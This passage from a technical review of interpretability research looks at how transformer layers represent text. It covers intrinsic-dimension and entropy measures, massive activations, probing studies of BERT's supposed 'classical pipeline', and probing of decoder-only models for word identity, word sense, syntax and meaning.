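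The width of the hidden states can't have caused this expansion, because it is the same at every layer. The average cosine similarity between texts changed little. The vectors got longer, but that alone doesn't explain the expansion, because doubling every vector doubles all the distances and leaves their ratios unchanged. The vectors must also spread into additional directions. This would happen if attention gave each text an update in its own direction, at right angles to everything else, since that would add a similar amount to all the squared distances.

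A different measure supports this explanation. Schulte and Rügamer calculated how evenly the variance across texts was spread over the principal components, and this evenness rose and fell with depth much as the estimated dimension did. They recommend interpreting the dimension estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is spread.

The mathematical objection is correct, but an estimate can differ from the true dimension and still reflect a real change. If a thousand points are scattered over a strip one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, each point's neighbours lie along the strip, so the estimate is about 1. If a layer stretches the width to a metre, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to 2. The true dimension is 2 both before and after, but differences across the width were too small to affect which points are neighbours, and now they affect it as much as differences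 along the length do.

Most of Cheng and colleagues' findings don't depend on interpreting their estimates as dimensions. The peak in the estimates still appears only in trained models reading coherent text. The loss of the first layer's neighbours was measured by comparing ranks, and the probe results don't use the dimension estimates. But the claim that the middle layers represent text on a surface with more dimensions than the surface they started from has to be dropped.

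### Entropy falls in the middle layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that the hidden states of a decoder-only model become more compressed in its middle layers, which seems to conflict with the previous result.

Their measure is *matrix-based entropy*. For one text, they stack the hidden states of all its tokens into a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between tokens. Each eigenvalue λᵢ gives the strength of one direction, in squared length. Dividing by the total turns them into shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

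S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

They mostly use this version, which belongs to a larger family of entropies. With ten equally strong directions, S is log 10, or 2.30. If one direction has 90% of the total and the other nine share the rest equally, S is 0.54, which is equivalent to about 1.7 equally strong directions, since e^0.54 is about 1.7.

The researchers call this *prompt entropy* when the rows are the tokens of one text, and *dataset entropy* when each row is the average vector of a different text.

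On Wikipedia text, the prompt entropy of Pythia-410M dropped strongly in the middle layers and then recovered, while BERT's stayed high throughout. The dip grew during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. Among five image models, the only one trained to predict the next patch of an image had a similar dip. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training (predicting the next item from the previous ones) causes the compression.

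Next-token training can't be enough to produce a strong dip. In their own results, Skean and colleagues describe Mamba's curves as flatter than Pythia's, and Mamba is also a next-token model, though it processes text without attention.

#### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a more specific cause: in many decoders, the hidden state of the special token at the start of the text becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than usual. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these *massive activations* emerge in a single layer. They persist through the middle of the network, and near the end the other tokens' vectors grow to a similar length.

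If a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, its entropy is log 100, or 4.6. If the first vector becomes 100 times longer and the other 99 stay the same, the first accounts for 99% of the total squared length and the entropy falls to 0.10, equivalent to 1.1 directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version. Let c be the squared length of the first vector divided by the summed squared lengths of the others, and let α measure how closely the others line up with it, from 0 to 1. The strongest direction then has a share of at least

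(c + α) / (c + 1)

which approaches 1 as c grows, whatever the other tokens contain. In Pythia-410M, the upper limit on entropy that follows from this was almost exactly the measured value in the middle layers.

In Llama-3-8B, the researchers also removed what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the starting token, without directly altering any other position. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models, the long vector develops in several stages, and the researchers had to block every stage to remove the dip in entropy completely.

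This explains why Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the raw outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, but much lower entropy after the model had added those outputs to the residual stream. The stream still contains the long vector that an earlier layer put there.

It might also explain why Pythia and Mamba differ. Many attention heads in the middle layers give most of their weight to the starting token, which seems to let them contribute almost nothing when their output wouldn't be useful. Mamba has no attention heads, so it doesn't need such a token. This is a guess, but it fits the data better than the idea that next-token training is enough.

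Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still describe the middle of the network as a phase in which the model compresses its input. Their intervention shows that one long vector lowers the entropy, but it doesn't show that the other tokens' vectors contain less information. Like outlier dimensions, the long vectors can also push the CKA between two middle layers close to 1 if a researcher keeps every token as a row, so leaving out the starting token is safer.

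#### Why the peak and the dip are compatible

The peak in dimension and the dip in entropy can occur in the same layers of the same model because they are measured on different sets of vectors. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts, whereas prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text. Different texts can spread apart even while one token dominates each of them. When Schulte and Rügamer computed entropy across texts, it rose in the early layers, in agreement with the dimension estimates. Whether the middle layers "compress" or "expand" therefore depends on which vectors are compared.

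### The last layer is rarely the best summary of a text

Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer is. They used the hidden states as *embeddings*, vectors that summarise a whole text, on 32 tasks that included classifying, clustering and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. An earlier paper, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, gives the averages for three models:

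| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba-130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| LLM2Vec-8B, a decoder adapted for embeddings | 64.7% | 66.8% |

Choosing the best-scoring layer accounts for some of the gap between it and the last layer, because the best layer can't score below the last one if the last one is among the candidates. But this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on a wider range of larger decoder-only models, performance consistently peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, 10% to 20% above the early and late layers.

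Low entropy may not explain why the middle layers produce better embeddings than the last, although both groups argue that compression removes irrelevant detail. Mamba compresses much less, and its best layer still beat its last by four points. Rizwan and colleagues dispute the link because they found weak embeddings around the entropy minimum and better ones in later layers. A separate question is whether the long first vector contributes anything to the embeddings. Removing it and running the 32 tasks again could settle this.

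A simpler explanation is that the model is trained to predict the next token. The last layer therefore has to favour whatever distinguishes one possible next token from another, while a good summary of a text should reflect its topic and meaning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested both uses of the hidden states on the same models. When they applied the output step to intermediate layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models it improved most sharply in the last layers. On a set of school science questions, a linear probe did best in the middle layers and then got worse, but the model's own answers, read out through the output step, barely improved until about halfway and then kept improving up to the last layer.

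## What probing found in the layers of BERT

Most methods for testing what a layer encodes, and most of the arguments about those methods, come from work on BERT and its immediate predecessors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, dates the peak of this work to 2016–2019. The best-known result, which has only partly held up, is that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing program: parts of speech, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, then which words refer to the same thing.

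### How a probing experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know where BERT encodes parts of speech.

1. Take a collection of sentences in which annotators have labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on.
2. Run the sentences through BERT without changing its weights, and save each word's hidden state at every layer.
3. For each layer, train a separate probe to predict the label from the hidden state alone. The simplest kind is linear: it gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, and picks the label with the highest score.
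4. Measure each probe's accuracy on new sentences and compare the layers.
5. Compare the accuracies with those from always guessing the commonest label, and from the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of BERT.

In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a linear probe on BERT's last layer identified the correct part of speech, out of 12 broad categories, for 92% of words. Always guessing the most common category would have been right for 32%. This large difference does not establish whether the layer already encoded part of speech or the probe learned to infer it, or whether BERT uses the information.

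### Probes that learn the task themselves

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can recognise the word can therefore memorise its label, even if the model doesn't represent the category "noun".

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag from the same set of 45. "Sister" might have tag 17 wherever it occurs. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task* its *selectivity*. They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks rather than a transformer.

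| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real parts of speech but 21.6 points higher on random tags, so it used almost all of its extra capacity for memorising.

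The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

Selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe. The paper's own method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Random tags are easier to learn from a layer that encodes word identity clearly. In a masked-word model, word identity fades and then partly recovers near the top, so selectivity could be higher in the middle layers for this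 reason alone.

Another answer to the problem is to measure how much effort it takes to extract the labels. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed using *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to convey the probe. One way to compute it is to send the labels in batches and retrain the probe after each batch. With 45 equally likely tags, sending a label takes 5.5 bits before the probe is trained and 0.15 bits once the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9.

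Suppose there are 10,000 labels. If the probe reaches its final accuracy after 1,000 of them on one layer, encoding all the labels takes about 6,900 bits. If it takes 5,000 labels on another layer, the total is about 28,200 bits. The property is much easier to extract from the layer with the smaller total, even though final accuracy could be the same on both.

### Information that the model does not use

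Control tasks and description length don't show whether BERT uses a property. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing the property and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

The researchers trained a linear probe and deleted from the hidden states the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output step. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in the input.

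| Property removed from the last layer | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

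The probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information harmed them a lot, mostly for function words: BERT replaced words such as "and" and "of" with words such as "rotate" and "say". Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no detectable correlation with the damage, but six is a small sample. The result for grammatical relations is also weak evidence, because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random ruined the predictions too.

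The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can also remove correlated information. Even so, the phrase result shows that a model's output step doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read from the last layer. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries.

### The pipeline in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick compared the depth at which BERT encodes eight properties. They used *edge probing*, which sets the same kind of task for each property. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label for the single stretch or for the relation between the two. It never receives the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the context must come from those vectors.

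Two measures summarise the results. For the *scalar mixing weights*, the probe for a task τ receives a weighted mixture of all the layers:

h(i, τ) = γ Σₗ s(l) h(i, l), with s = softmax(a)

where h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, layer 0 is the embedding, and γ is a scaling factor. Training sets the numbers a along with the rest of the probe, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The average layer under these weights is the *centre of gravity*:

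E_s[l] = Σₗ l · s(l)

For the *cumulative scores*, the researchers trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, the next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on. The contribution of a layer is the gain from adding it, and the *expected layer* is the average depth of the gains:

Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

E_Δ[l] = Σₗ l · Δ(l) / Σₗ Δ(l)

For example, if the scores in a four-layer model are 80, 90, 94, 95 and 95, the gains are 10, 4, 1 and 0. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1)/15, or 1.4.

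The results for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, were:

| Property | Example | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "brand" is a noun | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Named entities | "Disney" is an organisation | 4.6 | 13.2 |
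| Semantic roles | who does something and to whom | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | "it" refers to Disney | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Semantic proto-roles | whoever endorses a plan is aware of doing so | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relations | the pressure caused the burst | 9.4 | 12.8 |

Tenney and colleagues conclude that the properties appear in the order of the traditional pipeline: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, coreference. The expected layers mostly follow this order, although named entities come before dependencies. The centres of gravity are much closer together, and by this measure two of the most semantic tasks come before constituents.

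The two measures also place the same property at very different depths. For parts of speech, most of the gain comes in the first few layers, but the mixing weights centre on the middle of the model. The measures differ because the expected layer reflects where a property first becomes readable, while the mixing weights reflect which layers are most useful to a probe with access to all of them. A later layer may encode the property more clearly than the layer where it first appears.

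#### Sentences out of order

These figures are averages over many sentences. The researchers also tracked how the cumulative probes' predictions for single sentences changed as layers were added. One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where Toronto is a team and "smoked" means "beat". The probes identified Toronto's semantic role, the one beaten, by layer 2 or 3. They first labelled Toronto as a place, and the label changed to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. In this sentence, the semantic role was therefore resolved before the entity type, the reverse of the average order.

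In another sentence, "china today" blacked out a television interview. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. They corrected the part of speech in layers 3 to 5 and the entity type in layers 4 and 5, and began to label "china today" as the agent of "blacked out" in layers 6 to 9. In this case the corrections followed the pipeline order, but the probes still revised an early label.

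Tenney and colleagues say that BERT can revise low-level decisions using high-level information. The Toronto sentence is consistent with this, but the order of two changes doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Surface, syntax and meaning

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. They trained separate probes on each of BERT-base's 12 layers, using the hidden state of the special token at the start of the sentence. Their ten probing tasks come from the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues later used on decoder-only models.

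| What the probe had to detect | Kind of task | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9% | 96.2% (layer 3) | 69.5% |
| Which word the sentence contains | surface | 24.9% | 69.8% (layer 4) | 49.1% |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9% | 41.3% (layer 6) | 34.7% |
| Main constituents | syntactic | 63.6% | 84.1% (layer 7) | 76.5% |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 50.3% | 87.0% (layer 9) | 86.4% |
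| Tense | semantic | 82.2% | 90.0% (layer 9) | 89.5% |
| Subject singular or plural | semantic | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% |
| Object singular or plural | semantic | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% |
| Noun or verb replaced | semantic | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% |
| Two clauses in the wrong order | semantic | 53.9% | 78.7% (layer 9) | 74.9% |

Jawahar and colleagues summarise BERT's layers as encoding surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The pattern is clear for surface information. Training made sentence length harder to read from layer 12, where a probe could predict it with about 91% accuracy in an untrained BERT.

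The rest of the summary doesn't fit the table well. Only one of the five semantic tasks peaks at the top, and the other four peak between layers 6 and 9, where the syntactic tasks also peak. The labels are also debatable, since a subject's number is at least as much a matter of grammar as of meaning.

Another test in the same paper supports the idea that harder grammatical problems need more layers. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. When no noun of the wrong number came between subject and verb, a probe predicted the verb's number with 91% accuracy from layer 1 and 96% from layer 8. With one such noun, the accuracies were 40% and 76%. With four, accuracy peaked at 49%, from layer 9.

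### Objections to the pipeline

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested both sets of results statistically. Using the data from Jawahar and colleagues, Niu, Lu and Penn ranked the tasks as surface, syntactic or semantic and correlated the rank with each task's best layer. The correlation was 0.60 for all ten tasks, but fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Choosing a best layer also exaggerates small differences. For tense, for example, layers 6 to 11 were within 0.3 percentage points of one another.

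For the eight edge-probing tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (0.93), but the centre of gravity did not (0.32, p = 0.44). Niu and colleagues argue that the expected layer is misleading because it reflects both how late the gains come and how widely they are spread. If all 24 layers contributed equally to a task, its expected layer would be 12.5, even though layer 12 would be no more important than layer 1. The gains were more evenly spread for the more semantic tasks. The largest single gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. Coreference therefore has an expected layer of 9.5 because of many small gains in later layers, not because BERT resolves it around layer 9.

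Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, that learns a separate set of layer weights for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds. Surface tasks again relied on lower layers, while the layers used for syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped. The correlation with the pipeline order was 0.50 with the surface tasks included and 0.13 without them. The layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks, and this spread changed with the seed. The weights on words were more stable than the weights on layers. To detect tense, for example, the probe put most of its weight on the verb at nearly every layer.

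A high weight shows only that a layer was useful for one probe, and another probe might do equally well with different layers. The instability across seeds also counts against any precise claim about which layer encodes a property.

#### The labels affect the layers

The depth at which BERT encodes semantic roles also depends on the annotation scheme. In "Mary bought a book", Mary is ARG0 in PropBank, the Agent in VerbNet, and the Buyer in FrameNet. English PropBank numbers its roles in much the same way for all verbs, whereas VerbNet and FrameNet group verbs by meaning.

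In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed a multilingual BERT for PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet roles, using the same sentences for all three and separate mixing weights for the verb and its argument. For the argument, the weights were mostly larger for the layers that a probe for grammatical relations also used. For the verb, the English PropBank probe used those same layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, which encode the identity of the word.

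The German PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet annotations, so they depend more on the verb's meaning than the English ones do, and the probe used layers much like those it used for FrameNet. This is convincing evidence that the layers a probe uses depend on what the labels mean rather than on the name of the scheme. Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found that, broadly, word-level properties were encoded in earlier layers than sentence-level ones.

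Within a single task, the most useful layers can differ from label to label. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found this for parts of speech in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They recommend combining layers instead of using only the layer with the best overall score.

#### Readable early, used late

The removal experiments also conflict with the pipeline account, which places part-of-speech information in the early layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed this information from one layer of BERT-base at a time, word prediction accuracy fell most at layer 11, where it dropped 41 percentage points more than when they removed random directions.

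Part of this difference probably arises because later layers can restore information removed from earlier ones. When information was removed at any of the first seven layers, later layers restored much of it, and a probe lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When it was removed at a higher layer, the probe lost 17 to 46 points. Almost no layers remain after layer 11 to restore the information, so removing it there can do more harm even if the earlier layers depend on parts of speech just as much.

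The results also depend on whether the input is masked. When a mask symbol replaced the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Most probing studies used unmasked words, so their results may not describe how BERT predicts masked ones.

#### Facts are not all in the last layer

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) looked for factual knowledge instead of grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", followed by a mask symbol. BERT's own output step works only on the last layer, so they trained a new one for each layer and counted how often it ranked the right word first.

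The number of correct answers increased with depth, and rose steeply after layer 8. But the last layer missed some facts that earlier layers got right. These made up 18% of the facts found in any layer on one set of questions, and about a third on the others. For example, layer 10 completed "Rocky Balboa was born in" with "Philadelphia", but the last layer ranked Philadelphia 26th.

Some of these losses may be due to chance. A fact counts as found if any layer gives the right answer, so a twelve-layer model has twelve chances of a lucky hit, compared with one for the last layer alone. But chance doesn't easily explain why, for 7% of the types of fact in the largest set, such as which organisation something is a member of, results were better overall at an intermediate layer than at the last.

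### What survives of the claim

Probes recover surface features such as sentence length most easily from BERT's lower layers, and training makes these features harder to recover from the higher layers. More layers tend to help probes recover properties that depend on more of the sentence. These findings appear with several kinds of probe and in more than one language.

Information about syntax and meaning overlaps in BERT's middle and upper layers, and their order can change with the sentence, the random seed and the annotation scheme, so the evidence doesn't support separate stages for the two. Probing also gives little reason to read the layers as a sequence of operations, since a probe shows only the layer at which a property becomes readable from the hidden states.

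Reviewers now treat this research mainly as history, though its problems persist. Barez and colleagues credit probing with "a rich catalogue of information that was present in model activations", but caution that researchers must consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. Their survey places probing alongside newer methods meant to identify the mechanisms behind a model's output.

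### Similarity blocks after fine-tuning

The BERT similarity grids described earlier come from models that had received only general training. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) trained three relatives of BERT further, or fine-tuned them, on twelve tasks, one at a time. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used CKA to compare, across layers, the hidden states of the token from which the model makes its decision.

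Before fine-tuning, the similarity between ALBERT's layers fell gradually with the distance between them. After fine-tuning, the layers of both ALBERT and RoBERTa formed two sharply divided blocks, early and late, on nearly every task. Layers were similar within each block but had little in common with those in the other. In one example from the 24-layer ALBERT, the boundary came after about layer 10. Only the early block still resembled the original model.

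ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so the boundary must arise because the same computation has a different effect once the hidden state has changed enough.

Phang and colleagues suspected that the late layers did little for the task, and tested this by passing an intermediate layer's hidden states directly to the fine-tuned output step. In RoBERTa, leaving out the top four layers lowered accuracy on Yelp reviews only from 96.1% to 95.5%, with no further training. In this case, the highly similar layers were nearly interchangeable, as their similarity had suggested.

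A model fine-tuned to separate good reviews from bad ones may put most of the variance in its late layers along a single direction, and this alone can push CKA close to 1. The truncation experiment tests whether the remaining layers already encode the answer to the task, but not whether the layers are alike in other respects. Fine-tuning can make other information harder to read. The extended *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) found that a model fine-tuned to rank search results lost 35% of its facts, and one fine-tuned to answer questions lost 53%.

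ELECTRA, the remaining model, mostly lacked the blocks. Its late layers differed from one another on most tasks, and removing almost any number of them without retraining the output step ruined its performance. Phang and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA differs from the other models because it learned to detect replaced words rather than fill in masked ones, but they did not test this explanation.

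## What probing found in the layers of decoder-only models

Probing suggests that decoder-only models encode information across their layers in partly the same order as BERT. A word's identity is easiest to read from the early layers, its grammatical form is readable at every depth, and the meaning of a whole sentence usually becomes readable later. Studies disagree about the middle layers. Some find that sentence meaning is easiest to read there, while one finds a stretch where both the wording and the meaning are hard to read.

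### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, 21 of them decoder-only, for two properties of single words. The *lexeme* is the dictionary word behind a form, so "walk" and "walked" share a lexeme. The *inflection* is the grammatical form, such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share. They took sentences from annotated collections in six languages and trained a linear probe and a small neural network on each layer.

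In English, the linear probe identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, and its accuracy fell with depth in every model family. This drop was smallest in decoders with more than five billion parameters. Accuracy for inflection stayed at about 90% or above in every layer. The other languages showed the same contrast, though the size of the drop in lexeme accuracy varied. In Turkish, where words can take many suffixes and many forms are therefore rare, lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. In Russian and Chinese, it was still 60% to 80% in the later layers.

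Li and Subramani also ran control tasks, in which each word form gets a random label. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. They conclude that the high early accuracy for lexemes comes mostly from surface correlations. But the lexeme task is nearly the same as its control. A probe that can identify the form "walked" can map it to its lexeme as easily as to a random label, so the design almost guarantees low selectivity. The control is more informative for inflection, because "walked" and "jumped" share a real label, while their random labels are unrelated.

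A word's identity seems to persist across layers mainly because the residual stream carries it forward. Li and Subramani's probes identified lexemes in the middle layers with only 20% to 40% accuracy from attention outputs, compared with 60% to 90% from the residual stream. The probes could recover inflection from both.

In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, inflection was highly readable from the earliest saved checkpoints onwards. Lexemes were most readable early in training and became less so, particularly in the deeper layers. This would be expected if the model gradually learns to replace information about the current word with information that helps it predict the next one.

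Li and Subramani also changed the inflection that a probe detected in a word's hidden state. They subtracted the average hidden state of "-ed" forms from that of "-ing" forms and added the difference to the hidden state of a word such as "jumped". In most models, the probe then classified the word as an "-ing" form. This worked less well in the middle layers of models where a few directions account for nearly all the variance. The researchers judged success by the probe's classification, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have written different text.

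### The sense of a word in context

Some words have several senses, and a model can only tell from the context which one applies. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early result from Liu and colleagues, who in 2024 tested the 32 layers of Llama-2 on deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Information about the sense peaked around layers 6 to 8, about a fifth to a quarter of the way through. In encoders, later layers were typically more informative.

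In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the hidden states of the same word in two sentences, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". They used about 160 words with unrelated senses and about 90 words, such as "mouse", with related senses. The table gives the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) for the words with unrelated senses.

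| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors moved apart and then partly came back together, but the next-token predictions from the two vectors, computed by applying the output step at each layer, kept diverging until the end. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers still distinguish the senses, but in a form that cosine similarity largely misses.

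That is quite possible, because the output step exaggerates small differences. Suppose a model gives 50,000 tokens the same scores in two contexts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, except that "loan" scores 20 in the first context and "shore" scores 20 in the second. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is 0.998, but the top-scoring token in each context gets a probability of 99.9%.

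The distances in the table may not measure word sense at all. One of the published pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so no layer of a decoder can encode at that point that the bank belongs to a river. The distance for this pair must come from other differences in the preceding words.

As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, these distances were much smaller than those for the homonym pairs, with a median of 0.22 in the middle layers. But reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences in a homonym pair mostly don't. A better control would use one word with the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

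*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) gives a reason for that control. It reports the same curve for the sets of neurons active at each layer of GPT-2. Their overlap is high in the early layers, lowest in the middle and partly recovers at the end. The curve had this shape in all the conditions compared, so it may not be specific to differences of sense.

Scott and colleagues also ran the model on one sentence, replaced the ambiguous word's hidden state at one layer with the one from the other sentence, and checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the other sentence. The overlap was 23% to 34% for early layers, 66% to 79% for middle layers and about 95% for late ones. The late result is nearly guaranteed, since hardly any layers remain to change the vector before the output step. The middle result is more interesting because it suggests that the word's own vector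 already determines much of the prediction at that point.

Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to identify a word's sense from among the 1,000 most frequent senses in an annotated corpus. Accuracy dropped at intermediate depths and only partly recovered in the later layers. Many words have one dominant sense, so a probe can often identify the sense from the word alone. The drop may therefore reflect a loss of information about the word's identity rather than its sense.

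These results disagree on which layer is best, and there may be no single best layer. Scott and colleagues mention that Ma and colleagues used a corrected angular measure on BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 and found that the best layer for separating senses depended on the model family.

### Grammatical structure

*Derivational Probing* (2025) tests whether a model works out small phrases before the structure of the whole sentence. The method uses a *structural probe*, which learns a matrix B so that distances between the transformed vectors of words match their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree:

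‖B hᵢ − B hⱼ‖ ≈ number of links between words i and j

In "The film received positive reviews from critics", "film" is one link from the main verb "received", and "positive" is two links away, through "reviews". The researchers reconstructed each tree from the predicted distances and counted the correct links. They then computed the expected layer separately for links inside a phrase, such as "positive" to "reviews", and for links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it.

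The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the links to the main verb, so BERT appears to build the sentence from the bottom up. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, the two kinds of link had similar expected layers, which suggests that GPT-2 processes both at once.

The attention mask is a plausible explanation. GPT-2 has no access to the verb when it processes "The film", or to the object when it processes "received". It has to attach each word to an unfinished sentence, whereas BERT can complete the phrases and then connect them. But as Niu and colleagues found with BERT, the expected layer doesn't separate how late the gains come from how widely they are spread, so similar averages for GPT-2 don't prove that the two kinds of link develop together.

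*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compares finite clauses, which have a tensed verb, with infinitival and bare clauses in 13 more recent decoder-only models from four families. In every model, finite clauses produced a larger separation in the hidden states than bare clauses did. This effect was positive and statistically significant at a median of 94% of a model's layers. The lowest share was 63%, in Gemma-3-1B. It would therefore be misleading to say that one layer, or even one band of layers, encodes this aspect of grammar.

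### Sentences matched in grammar or in meaning

Acevedo and colleagues compared grammar and meaning in the same models and with the same measure, mostly in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They used chatbots to write 2,098 short English sentences that follow 96 templates, each template being a sequence of parts of speech. Each sentence then received several partners:

- A *syntax twin* with the same template but an unrelated meaning. For "We must carefully observe the rules", it is "We can barely see the stars".
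- A paraphrase with a different structure, "The rules must be followed with care".
- Translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

The similarity score is based on information imbalance, which compares the sentences' neighbours rather than comparing each sentence directly with its partner. If, at some layer, the nearest neighbour of sentence 5 among the originals is sentence 12, the score depends on where sentence 12's partner ranks among the nearest neighbours of sentence 5's partner. The score averages this rank over all sentences and both directions. A score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 315 out of 2,098, compared with about 1,049 by chance.

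#### Grammar is readable early, meaning later

Acevedo and colleagues made one vector per sentence by either concatenating or averaging the hidden states of its last few tokens. With concatenation, the syntax twins had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging lowered their similarity, but it stayed above 0.4. The paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones, with a clear decline only at the last layer. Averaging raised the paraphrases' similarity.

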